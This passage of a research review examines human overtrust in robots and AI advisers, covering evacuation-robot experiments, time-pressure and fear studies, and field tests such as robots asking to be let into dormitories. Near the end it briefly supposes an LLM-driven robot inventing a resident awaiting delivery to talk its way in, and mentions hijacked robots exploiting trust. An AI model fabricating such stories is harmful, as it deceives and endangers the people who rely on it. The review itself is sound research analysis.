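People can also be unsure how reliable the adviser is. They can learn this from experience, but a long run of good results may make them stop checking too soon. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between an outing, shown as a video of the jungle, and a boring car trip to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

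The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58%) had died. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have kept the cat safe whatever the robot did. People came close to that in the first week. If everyone had then checked on a random third of days, as the average for week 3 suggests, about 30% to 45% of the cats would have died, depending on whether a check on the third day came too late. The actual death rate was higher, which suggests that many people had almost stopped checking.

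Warnings beforehand had little lasting effect. Half the participants watched a video of the robot preparing food badly, and their trust ratings started at an average of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who watched it work properly. After one week of successful feeding, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Cats died less often in the group that saw the bad demonstration (52% against 64%), but this could easily be chance. Customer reviews of the robot made even less difference.

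The experiment measures checking rather than acceptance of advice, because the robot only fed the cat. Some people may also have stopped checking because the car trips were boring and nobody's real pet was in danger. Still, building staff could stop checking a guide robot after repeated successful drills, even though drills without smoke would be poor evidence of how well it navigates in smoke.

### When people have little time

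Researchers have seldom varied a deadline on its own in experiments with robots. In the closest comparison, Nayyar and Wagner ran a version of the office simulation in which they asked people to leave without staging an emergency, but this removed the danger as well as the deadline. Without the emergency, fewer people followed the robot after a late promise but more followed it after an early one, so the emergency did not simply make people more compliant.

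Experiments with automated advice on a screen separate the conditions better. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. In their second experiment, with 316 people, some participants saw one timer for the whole session and another for each puzzle. When an AI recommendation appeared before people had answered, they accepted wrong recommendations 41% of the time without the timers and 59% with them.

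Despite the extra acceptance, the timers reduced people's accuracy much less when they saw the recommendation first (from 77% to 74%) than when they had no advice (from 66% to 51%). A deadline that makes people's own judgement worse gives them a good reason to rely more on an adviser, even though they will also accept more of its mistakes.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work both with and without timers, and found no clear increase in acceptance of wrong recommendations when the timers were on. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, so this design probably understated the effect of a deadline.

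*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result by Tatasciore and Loft. People assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. In a pathology task reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reliance on AI advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Average confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5), so haste may increase acceptance without making people feel less sure, though the increase in reliance was small.

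Despite its title, the face-matching experiment is weaker evidence about haste, because people could take as long as they liked to answer. Hua and colleagues varied only how long they showed each pair of faces: two, five or ten seconds. People changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. The reported averages imply that their first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten, so they disagreed with the program more often after the shorter view. Those extra disagreements probably account for about half of the extra switching. The rest may come from people being less sure of what they had seen.

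Other experiments found no effect of time pressure, or the opposite effect. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people searching X-ray images depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. The aid was right only 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. According to the paper, earlier studies that found an effect also put people under much stronger time pressure.

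*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had more time to make their final decision. Participants generally kept their first answer. People need time to read advice and compare it with what they already think, so someone with only a few seconds left may ignore it.

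These results could fit together if a deadline pushes people towards whichever choice takes the least work. Accepting advice is quicker than solving the problem when the advice comes first, but people who have already decided can save time by keeping their answer. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this idea. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, acceptance of wrong advice rose only from 36% without timers to 44% with them, an increase that could be chance.

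If the idea is right, people in a hurry should be more likely to follow a robot that is already pointing the way when they come out of a room, and less likely to follow one that stops them on their way to an exit to explain a better route. Asking people to choose an exit before the robot points to one might make them more careful, but it would also delay them. In the alien task under time pressure, people took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they had to answer before getting advice.

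Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, with or without AI advice. The only reported effect on how often participants attacked came from the situation, such as whether civilians were at risk. However, if the AI recommended attacking and holding back equally often, participants could accept much more of its advice without changing the total number of attacks.

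The participants also rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. Ratings averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 with the short deadline and 73 with the long one. These differences are small, but they would matter if people who feel less responsible also check advice less carefully. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), a trial registered in August, is intended to study deadlines together with payment, which could help show whether people check more when mistakes cost them money.

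### When people are afraid

Fear may change what people notice and where they want to go. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which the stress of time pressure narrowed people's perception, leaving them less vigilant and less able to use the information in front of them. Drawing on research into real fires, the psychologist Jonathan Sime argued in the 1980s that people in danger move towards familiar places and people rather than simply heading for the nearest exit. For example, a customer may walk past a fire door to reach the entrance, or a parent may go back for a child.

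Each effect makes a different prediction about a guide robot.

| What fear does | People should follow the robot more when | People should follow it less when |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows attention | it is the most noticeable thing in view | a flashing exit sign competes with it |
| Draws people to familiar places | it leads back to the entrance | it leads to an exit they have never used |
| Draws people to familiar people | they are alone and have already spent time with it | their friends or family are going another way |

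The smoky corridor experiment at Georgia Tech does not test these predictions well. The robot was both the most noticeable thing in view and the volunteers' only companion, so their choice of an unfamiliar exit is only weak evidence against a tendency to head for familiar places. They may also not have been frightened enough for any of these effects to appear.

In simulations, people have often followed a crowd despite a robot's suggestions, according to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023). This could also be informational conformity, since the crowd is made up of strangers rather than familiar people.

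The maze experiments come closest to varying danger while keeping some time pressure. Fewer people took the robot into the first maze when their character's life was at stake than when they were playing for a bonus (p < 0.01). Imagined danger therefore seems to have made people more cautious about the robot rather than more willing to let it decide. But people at home may be more careful about a choice they imagine to be dangerous without feeling afraid.

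To test fear separately, researchers could keep the exits and the deadline the same and vary only how alarming the surroundings are, for example by adding the smell of smoke and the sound of screams for half the participants. Measuring heart rate would show whether the alarming version frightened people more.

### Training responders with a robot

After an earthquake or a train crash, responders must quickly decide which casualties to treat first, which is called triage. Unlike most people caught in a fire, they can practise with a robot beforehand. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a game in which players examine casualties' vital signs while a robot teammate gives subtle hints. In a version described in *Seeing Robots as Teammates*, players heard a short lecture, took a test, sorted ten patients, then took another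 test.

The psychologist Hansol Rheem and his team told one group of players that a person was controlling the robot remotely, a second group that it was an autonomous AI collaborator, and a third that it was an AI competitor. Players who thought a person was controlling the robot improved the most, although Rheem had expected the most learning among those who thought it was autonomous. They also gave the robot more credit for their success, while players who thought it was an AI collaborator were more inclined to blame it for failures.

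Rheem suggests that people expect too much of an autonomous robot and lose trust when it gives them a hint instead of an answer. Alternatively, players may have taken the hints more seriously because they thought a person had chosen them. The university has not published group sizes or scores with these results, so the differences may be small or due to chance. The experiment varied what players believed about the robot, not how much time they had or how frightened they were.

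Rheem's team is extending the study to test ways of helping learners gradually develop the right level of trust in the AI. He hopes eventually to prepare professionals to work with such machines.

Machines that assess casualties are developing quickly. A University of Maryland team using drones and four-legged robots won the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). In the 2025 round, teams earned points for correctly identifying injuries and lost points for wrong reports (DARPA, *systems competition*). This scoring measures the machines' accuracy but not whether a medic would know when to overrule them.

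Rheem's game could test whether time pressure makes people accept more hints of every kind or makes them worse at telling good hints from bad ones. The robot would need to give some wrong hints, and only half of the players would have a time limit.

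## Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far had signed up for a study and knew that a researcher was nearby. A few researchers have instead put a robot in a public building and waited for people to come across it. The share of people who did what the robot asked ranged from about one in five to four in five, depending largely on whether the robot seemed to have a reason to be there.

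None of those people were in danger. Researchers study emergencies with mock fires, virtual reality and video. They have only begun to check whether people behave the same way with a physical robot, let alone in a real fire.

### A robot at a dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard student dormitories. As people walked up, it asked, "Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies from a few stock phrases. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting strangers in behind them, and less than a week earlier, students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way.

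In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of a made-up delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. In another, it was already inside and asked to be let out.

| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let me out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Let me in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Let me in, I am making a delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

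The delivery disguise made the clearest difference. People who met the plain robot often said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the disguised one thought it was delivering cookies. The disguise gave the robot an apparent purpose, much as the words "Emergency Guide Robot" did at Georgia Tech, but it was no evidence that the robot was allowed into the building.

Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups suppressed their private doubts. A simpler explanation is that a group has more people who might open the door. Most groups were pairs, and if each member helped independently at the individual rate of 19%, 34% of pairs would let the robot in, well below the observed 71%. But with only 16 individuals, the true individual rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%, and at 46% about 71% of pairs would let it in.

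The researchers also concluded that individuals were as likely to let the robot in as to let it out, because the difference between the two rates (19% and 40%) was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since an experiment with 26 people could not rule out a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

### People who thought of a bomb

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, but people still helped it in 13 of those. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, so the idea was plausible.

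These 13 trials are hard to explain as overtrust in the usual sense, because people who had thought of a bomb had not overlooked the harm. They may have considered a bomb extremely unlikely, but they gained almost nothing by opening the door, so even a tiny risk was not worth taking. Curiosity or politeness would explain their behaviour better. One student admitted that she had let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the dormitories' guards and staff would deal with the danger. If any of these explanations is right, reminding people that a robot could be dangerous may not stop them from helping it.

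The evidence is less striking if people thought of a bomb only after deciding whether to help. Booth and colleagues counted anyone who mentioned one at the door or in the interview afterwards, and some may not have considered it until an interviewer asked about their concerns. People who mentioned a bomb also seemed more likely to help than those who did not (p = 0.078). A bomb came up in 13 of the 42 trials in which people helped and 2 of the 30 in which they did not. The interview could explain this difference too, because the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused.

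The experiment also doesn't show that people are more careless with robots than with human strangers, because no human stranger asked to be let in. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts to follow airport employees into restricted areas.

### A robot guard and a silent courier

Agrawal and Williams gave a robot a more official role. On two Sunday afternoons, they stationed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of an exit from a public building. It told people that the exit was closed and to use another 30 metres away. The robot found and tracked faces by itself, so this is one of the few experiments in this report without a hidden operator.

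In the milder version, the robot held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other exit. In the more forceful version, the robot had no sign, but it raised its body and spread its arms if someone kept coming, and 29 of 48 people (60%) obeyed. The researchers took this as a hint that looking more authoritative does not increase compliance. However, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and removing the sign may have mattered more than adding the gestures.

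Their first report, *Robot authority and human obedience* (2017), stated that people who disobeyed the robot saw it as less humanlike and less safe. But the average humanlikeness ratings were close, at 2.74 out of 5 for those who obeyed and 2.55 for those who did not, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The safety ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers asked how safe people felt but labelled the top of the scale "extremely unsafe".

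People who obeyed this robot took a short detour, while those who disobeyed had to squeeze past it to reach the door button. Most people took the detour, which is weak evidence that they would go somewhere dangerous if a robot told them to. Still, between a fifth and two-fifths ignored the robot even though it was large and stood in their way, so people outside the laboratory probably don't do whatever a robot tells them.

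An experiment in a university library seems at first to support the sceptics more strongly. In April 2022, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues asked students to help test a courier robot by following it and delivering its packages (*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*). One route ended at a door marked as an alarmed emergency exit. Nobody opened it in any of the 14 valid trials.

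But the robot only beeped, without asking anyone to open the door. In some trials it also waited for a minute or nudged the door. Students who waited with it were unsure what it wanted, and all three who saw it nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning. One student put the package on the floor because a delivery driver "wouldn't open someone's door". These people had not refused a request, and even if they had taken the beep as a request, 14 trials with nobody complying would be compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 19%.

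The courier's earlier stop, outside an unmarked common room, is more informative. Only 2 of 11 individuals went in to deliver a package when the packages had no labels, compared with 5 of 7 when the packages carried the name of someone whose office was inside. These numbers are very small, but the label seems to have worked by making the robot's purpose clear, as the delivery disguise did at Harvard.

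Washburn and colleagues also tested what people notice while working with a robot. On another route, the robot stopped in a computer lab beside an emergency exit, and students had to look around for the correct office. Six of 14 individuals or groups noticed the exit when the robot only beeped, compared with none of 6 when it spoke. The speaking robot may have held more of their attention, though the difference could be chance. Most of these students missed a marked exit beside them in a calm library, so the volunteers at Georgia Tech may have missed the exit signs in the corridor without being frightened.

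### Substitutes for danger

A mock fire lets researchers test a real robot in a real building, but participants have to believe in the fire. Wagner's 2021 review points out that people may panic and hurt themselves if the emergency is convincing, and that researchers may learn little about behaviour in a real one if it isn't. The fight-or-flight response, which changes how people make decisions, starts only when they think they may be in danger. Word also spreads quickly on a campus, so researchers have to finish within a few days. Booth and colleagues excluded about ten people who had already heard about the robot at the door.

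Online video studies are cheaper than in-person ones and reach more people. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested how well video studies predict behaviour by running the same scene online and in person. A four-legged robot walked up to a door that it could not open. It either waited silently, or it looked at the nearby person, asked for help and looked at the door. Online, 385 people watched first-person videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the actions of the person in the video matched what they would have done. In person, 26 people met the robot at the same door.

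| | Silent robot | Robot that looked and asked |
|---|---|---|
| Online: "I would have responded like this" (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| In person: opened the door | 1 of 13 (8%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |

Viewers' ratings of the video correctly predicted which robot would get more help, but not how much help the silent robot would get. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale, yet almost nobody opened the door for it in person. Viewers were told to imagine the encounter and asked questions about it, whereas a passer-by may not realise that a silent robot needs help. Video may be enough to choose between two designs, but a designer who wants to know what share of people will comply would need to test the robot in person.

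Simulations of evacuations have a similar problem. Wagner reports that his laboratory had mixed success when it tried to confirm its simulation results with physical robots. In one successful comparison, people understood a robot's directions about equally well whether they saw a virtual robot, a video of a physical one or a robot in the room, but people may not follow directions they understand.

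The review describes a simulation by Nayyar and Wagner in which either one robot led people all the way to an exit, or stationary robots each directed them to the next. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

| Situation | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed directions from robot to robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
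| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

By contrast, Nayyar and colleagues found that about 95% of the 112 people in their physical tests followed the robot. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and the robot offered to lead people to a more distant and less familiar exit. They tested both individuals and groups, and two approaches to designing the robot. Even if everyone who refused had been in the same half of the sample, about 91% of that half would still have followed, so neither difference can have mattered nearly as much as the robot's method did in the simulation.

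The high overall rate also counts against the idea that people follow a guide robot only when they are alone. It does not show what they would do if a crowd ran the other way, and the simulation suggests that such a crowd could matter a great deal.

In this laboratory's work, people have tended to follow the robot less in an on-screen simulation than in a building, though one might expect them to take more risks in a simulation because nothing can hurt them. The robot's physical presence is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

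### What a headset can and cannot reproduce

Virtual reality is supposed to combine the safety of a simulation with some of the fear of a real emergency. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people's behavior in their virtual shooting matched earlier studies with physical robots, but gave no figures for the comparison. An earlier description of the same system, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, describes a plan to compare it directly with physical experiments. Without that comparison, the main known similarity is that many people follow a faulty robot in both settings.

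The best evidence that people in a headset can behave as people do in a real emergency comes from research on simulated school shootings. McClurg asked 150 men to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, to test whether robots could get in an attacker's way. He cites earlier work that compared such role-players with records of real attacks and found them statistically equivalent in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims.

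That is encouraging for the method, but the people who follow guide robots are the ones escaping. Their terror is harder to imitate than the calm, deliberate manner that McClurg says is typical of real attackers. Seven of the 172 people who began his experiment stopped because of emotional discomfort. Researchers have to let such people leave, but the results then leave out some of those who were reacting most strongly.

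Researchers could make a similar comparison for evacuees. In one virtual study from UC Merced, more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. People at the World Trade Center heard similar advice over loudspeakers in 2001, so survivors' accounts of what they did next could provide a rough benchmark.

A virtual robot cannot show what physical presence adds, however realistic it looks. A robot seen through a headset can seem to stand next to someone, but it cannot block their way or hurt them. In the Merced procedure, participants talk to the physical robot before they put on the headset and meet its virtual copy, so their trust in the copy may come partly from having met the real robot.

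People may also see a virtual robot differently from a physical one. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reports interviews with people who had worked with robots in one setting or the other. Those who worked with virtual robots based their trust on results and talked about the robot as a collaborator, and one called it "your eyes and your feet". Those who worked with physical robots played down the robot's autonomy, and its presence mattered more to their trust. If that pattern is general, a headset may exaggerate the sense of companionship that the Merced researchers think leads people to follow a robot.

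### Who takes part, and how often

Most participants in this research are young and at a university. The average age at the Harvard dormitories was 21, the library volunteers were all undergraduates, and the 26 people in Hauser and colleagues' door study were between 18 and 28. Students can usually walk easily, hear alarms and speak the local language. An evacuation robot would also have to guide children, hospital patients and visitors who don't speak that language. Wagner recommends testing whether people from as varied a group as possible can follow a robot's directions, partly because a robot that speaks only English could leave some people in greater danger than others.

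The robot is also the first that many participants have dealt with. Some may follow it to see what happens, as the student with the Snapchat video did. Novelty can also make people wary, and one student at Harvard backed away from the robot and used a different door. People who pass the same robot every morning will probably be less curious and less wary, so researchers cannot predict from first encounters whether they will follow it more or less.

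The few longer studies suggest that people's responses to a robot change over time. Andriella and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Maris and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In another, by Kontogiorgos and colleagues, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker after it had failed. Neither result is about emergencies, but both raise the possibility that regular users would be slower than first-time visitors to give up on a faulty robot.

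Studies of robots in streets and squares reach a wider range of people, though they have mostly recorded small favours. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports 29 occasions in 15.5 hours when passers-by helped a robot that was uncertain what to do. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, spent 20 hours with two robotic rubbish bins in New York and noted that few long-term studies take place in shared public spaces. Hidden operators controlled the bins, so the robot in an outdoor experiment is not necessarily more realistic than one in a laboratory.

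Independent replication would make the emergency results more convincing. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* notes that relatively few groups are developing guide robots. Wagner worked on the smoky-corridor experiment at Georgia Tech, the later physical evacuations and the virtual reality system that Holbrook's team uses. These experiments used different buildings and robots, but researchers who share methods can miss the same problems. The obedience results are more reassuring in this respect, because Maj and colleagues, a separate team, repeated the original experiment and found the same broad pattern.

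No ethics committee would let researchers expose people to a real fire and send some of them the wrong way, so the evidence on guide robots comes from people who were safe. Repeating the experiments will not change this, and the research includes no record of a real evacuation for comparison. Wagner's 2021 plan for introducing guide robots starts with simple machines that move to a nearby junction and point. If buildings adopt them, researchers could use ordinary fire drills to measure how many people follow accurate directions, without deceiving anyone.

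### Robots that can hold a conversation

At the Harvard dormitory, one student asked the robot whether it had a swipe card. The robot only repeated its request, but the student's group let it in anyway. A robot that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, could have answered the question, perhaps by saying that it had no card or by making up a resident who was expecting a delivery. Far more individuals helped the robot when it had cookies, a company name and one sentence about a delivery, so a plausible story might persuade many of the people who refused the robot without them.

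Some results from studies in which a hidden person operated the robot may apply better to robots that use language models than to the robots available at the time. An operator could follow what people said and respond sensibly, which few robots could do in 2016 but a language model can. A language model can also be wrong in fluent, confident sentences, much like a robot reading from a script.

The results are less likely to carry over when a robot adapts to the person. Experimenters usually have the robot say the same lines to everyone so that they can compare responses fairly. A conversational robot can try a second argument when the first one fails, and may remember which kind worked last time. Andriella and colleagues warn that people may see such personal treatment from a physical robot as caring or intentional, which could build trust but also make them easier to influence. To measure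 the effects of adapting to the person, researchers would have to let the conversation vary, assign people at random to robots with different instructions, and record whether each piece of advice was right.

Recent experiments with conversational or more advanced advisers do not suggest that people will become more careful. Students in the study by Jones and colleagues often kept taking advice from a chatbot that had repeatedly been wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family's healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants were more likely to side with the robot. Many did so even when they suspected a malfunction or third-party interference, whether the robot was more or less open about how it worked.

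The researchers call this overtrust and suggest that accepting a machine's answer takes less effort than questioning it. Siding with the robot may have been sensible for some participants, though, because a working robot's log could well be more reliable than a person's memory of whether they took a pill. That choice is harder to defend for participants who suspected that somebody had tampered with the robot.

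### When the robot is usually right

Whether people follow a robot too much depends on how good its advice is. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues described AI flexible enough to assess the context of an emergency as a remote goal. AI has advanced quickly since then, and a future guide robot may often have better information than the people it leads. But a robot can be good at conversation and still be bad at finding exits in smoke, so its advice should be judged by its accuracy at that task.

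In the smoky-building example from the first section, people who went their own way lost 0.6 minutes on average, and those who followed the robot to a locked door lost ten. Following is therefore the better choice if the robot is wrong less than 6% of the time. It is a mistake to follow a robot that is wrong 10% of the time or to refuse one that is wrong 1% of the time, even if the two situations look identical to the person deciding.

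Better advice also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose that looking at a floor plan takes 15 seconds and always reveals whether the robot is heading for a locked door. If the robot is wrong 10% of the time, checking avoids an average delay of a minute. If it is wrong 1% of the time, checking avoids an average delay of only six seconds, so someone on their own should follow the robot without checking.

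A group should still check. If 50 people are following the robot and one of them can warn the rest, the same 15-second look avoids an average of 6 seconds of delay per person, or 300 seconds in total. But each person has little reason to stop and may assume someone else has already looked. A building with very reliable robots might therefore need to assign someone on staff to check them.

None of this applies to a robot controlled by someone who means harm. Booth and colleagues point out that researchers have shown how to take over commercially available robots. An intruder would benefit if the robot conversed well and was nearly always right, because people would have good reason to trust it by the time the intruder used it to harm them.
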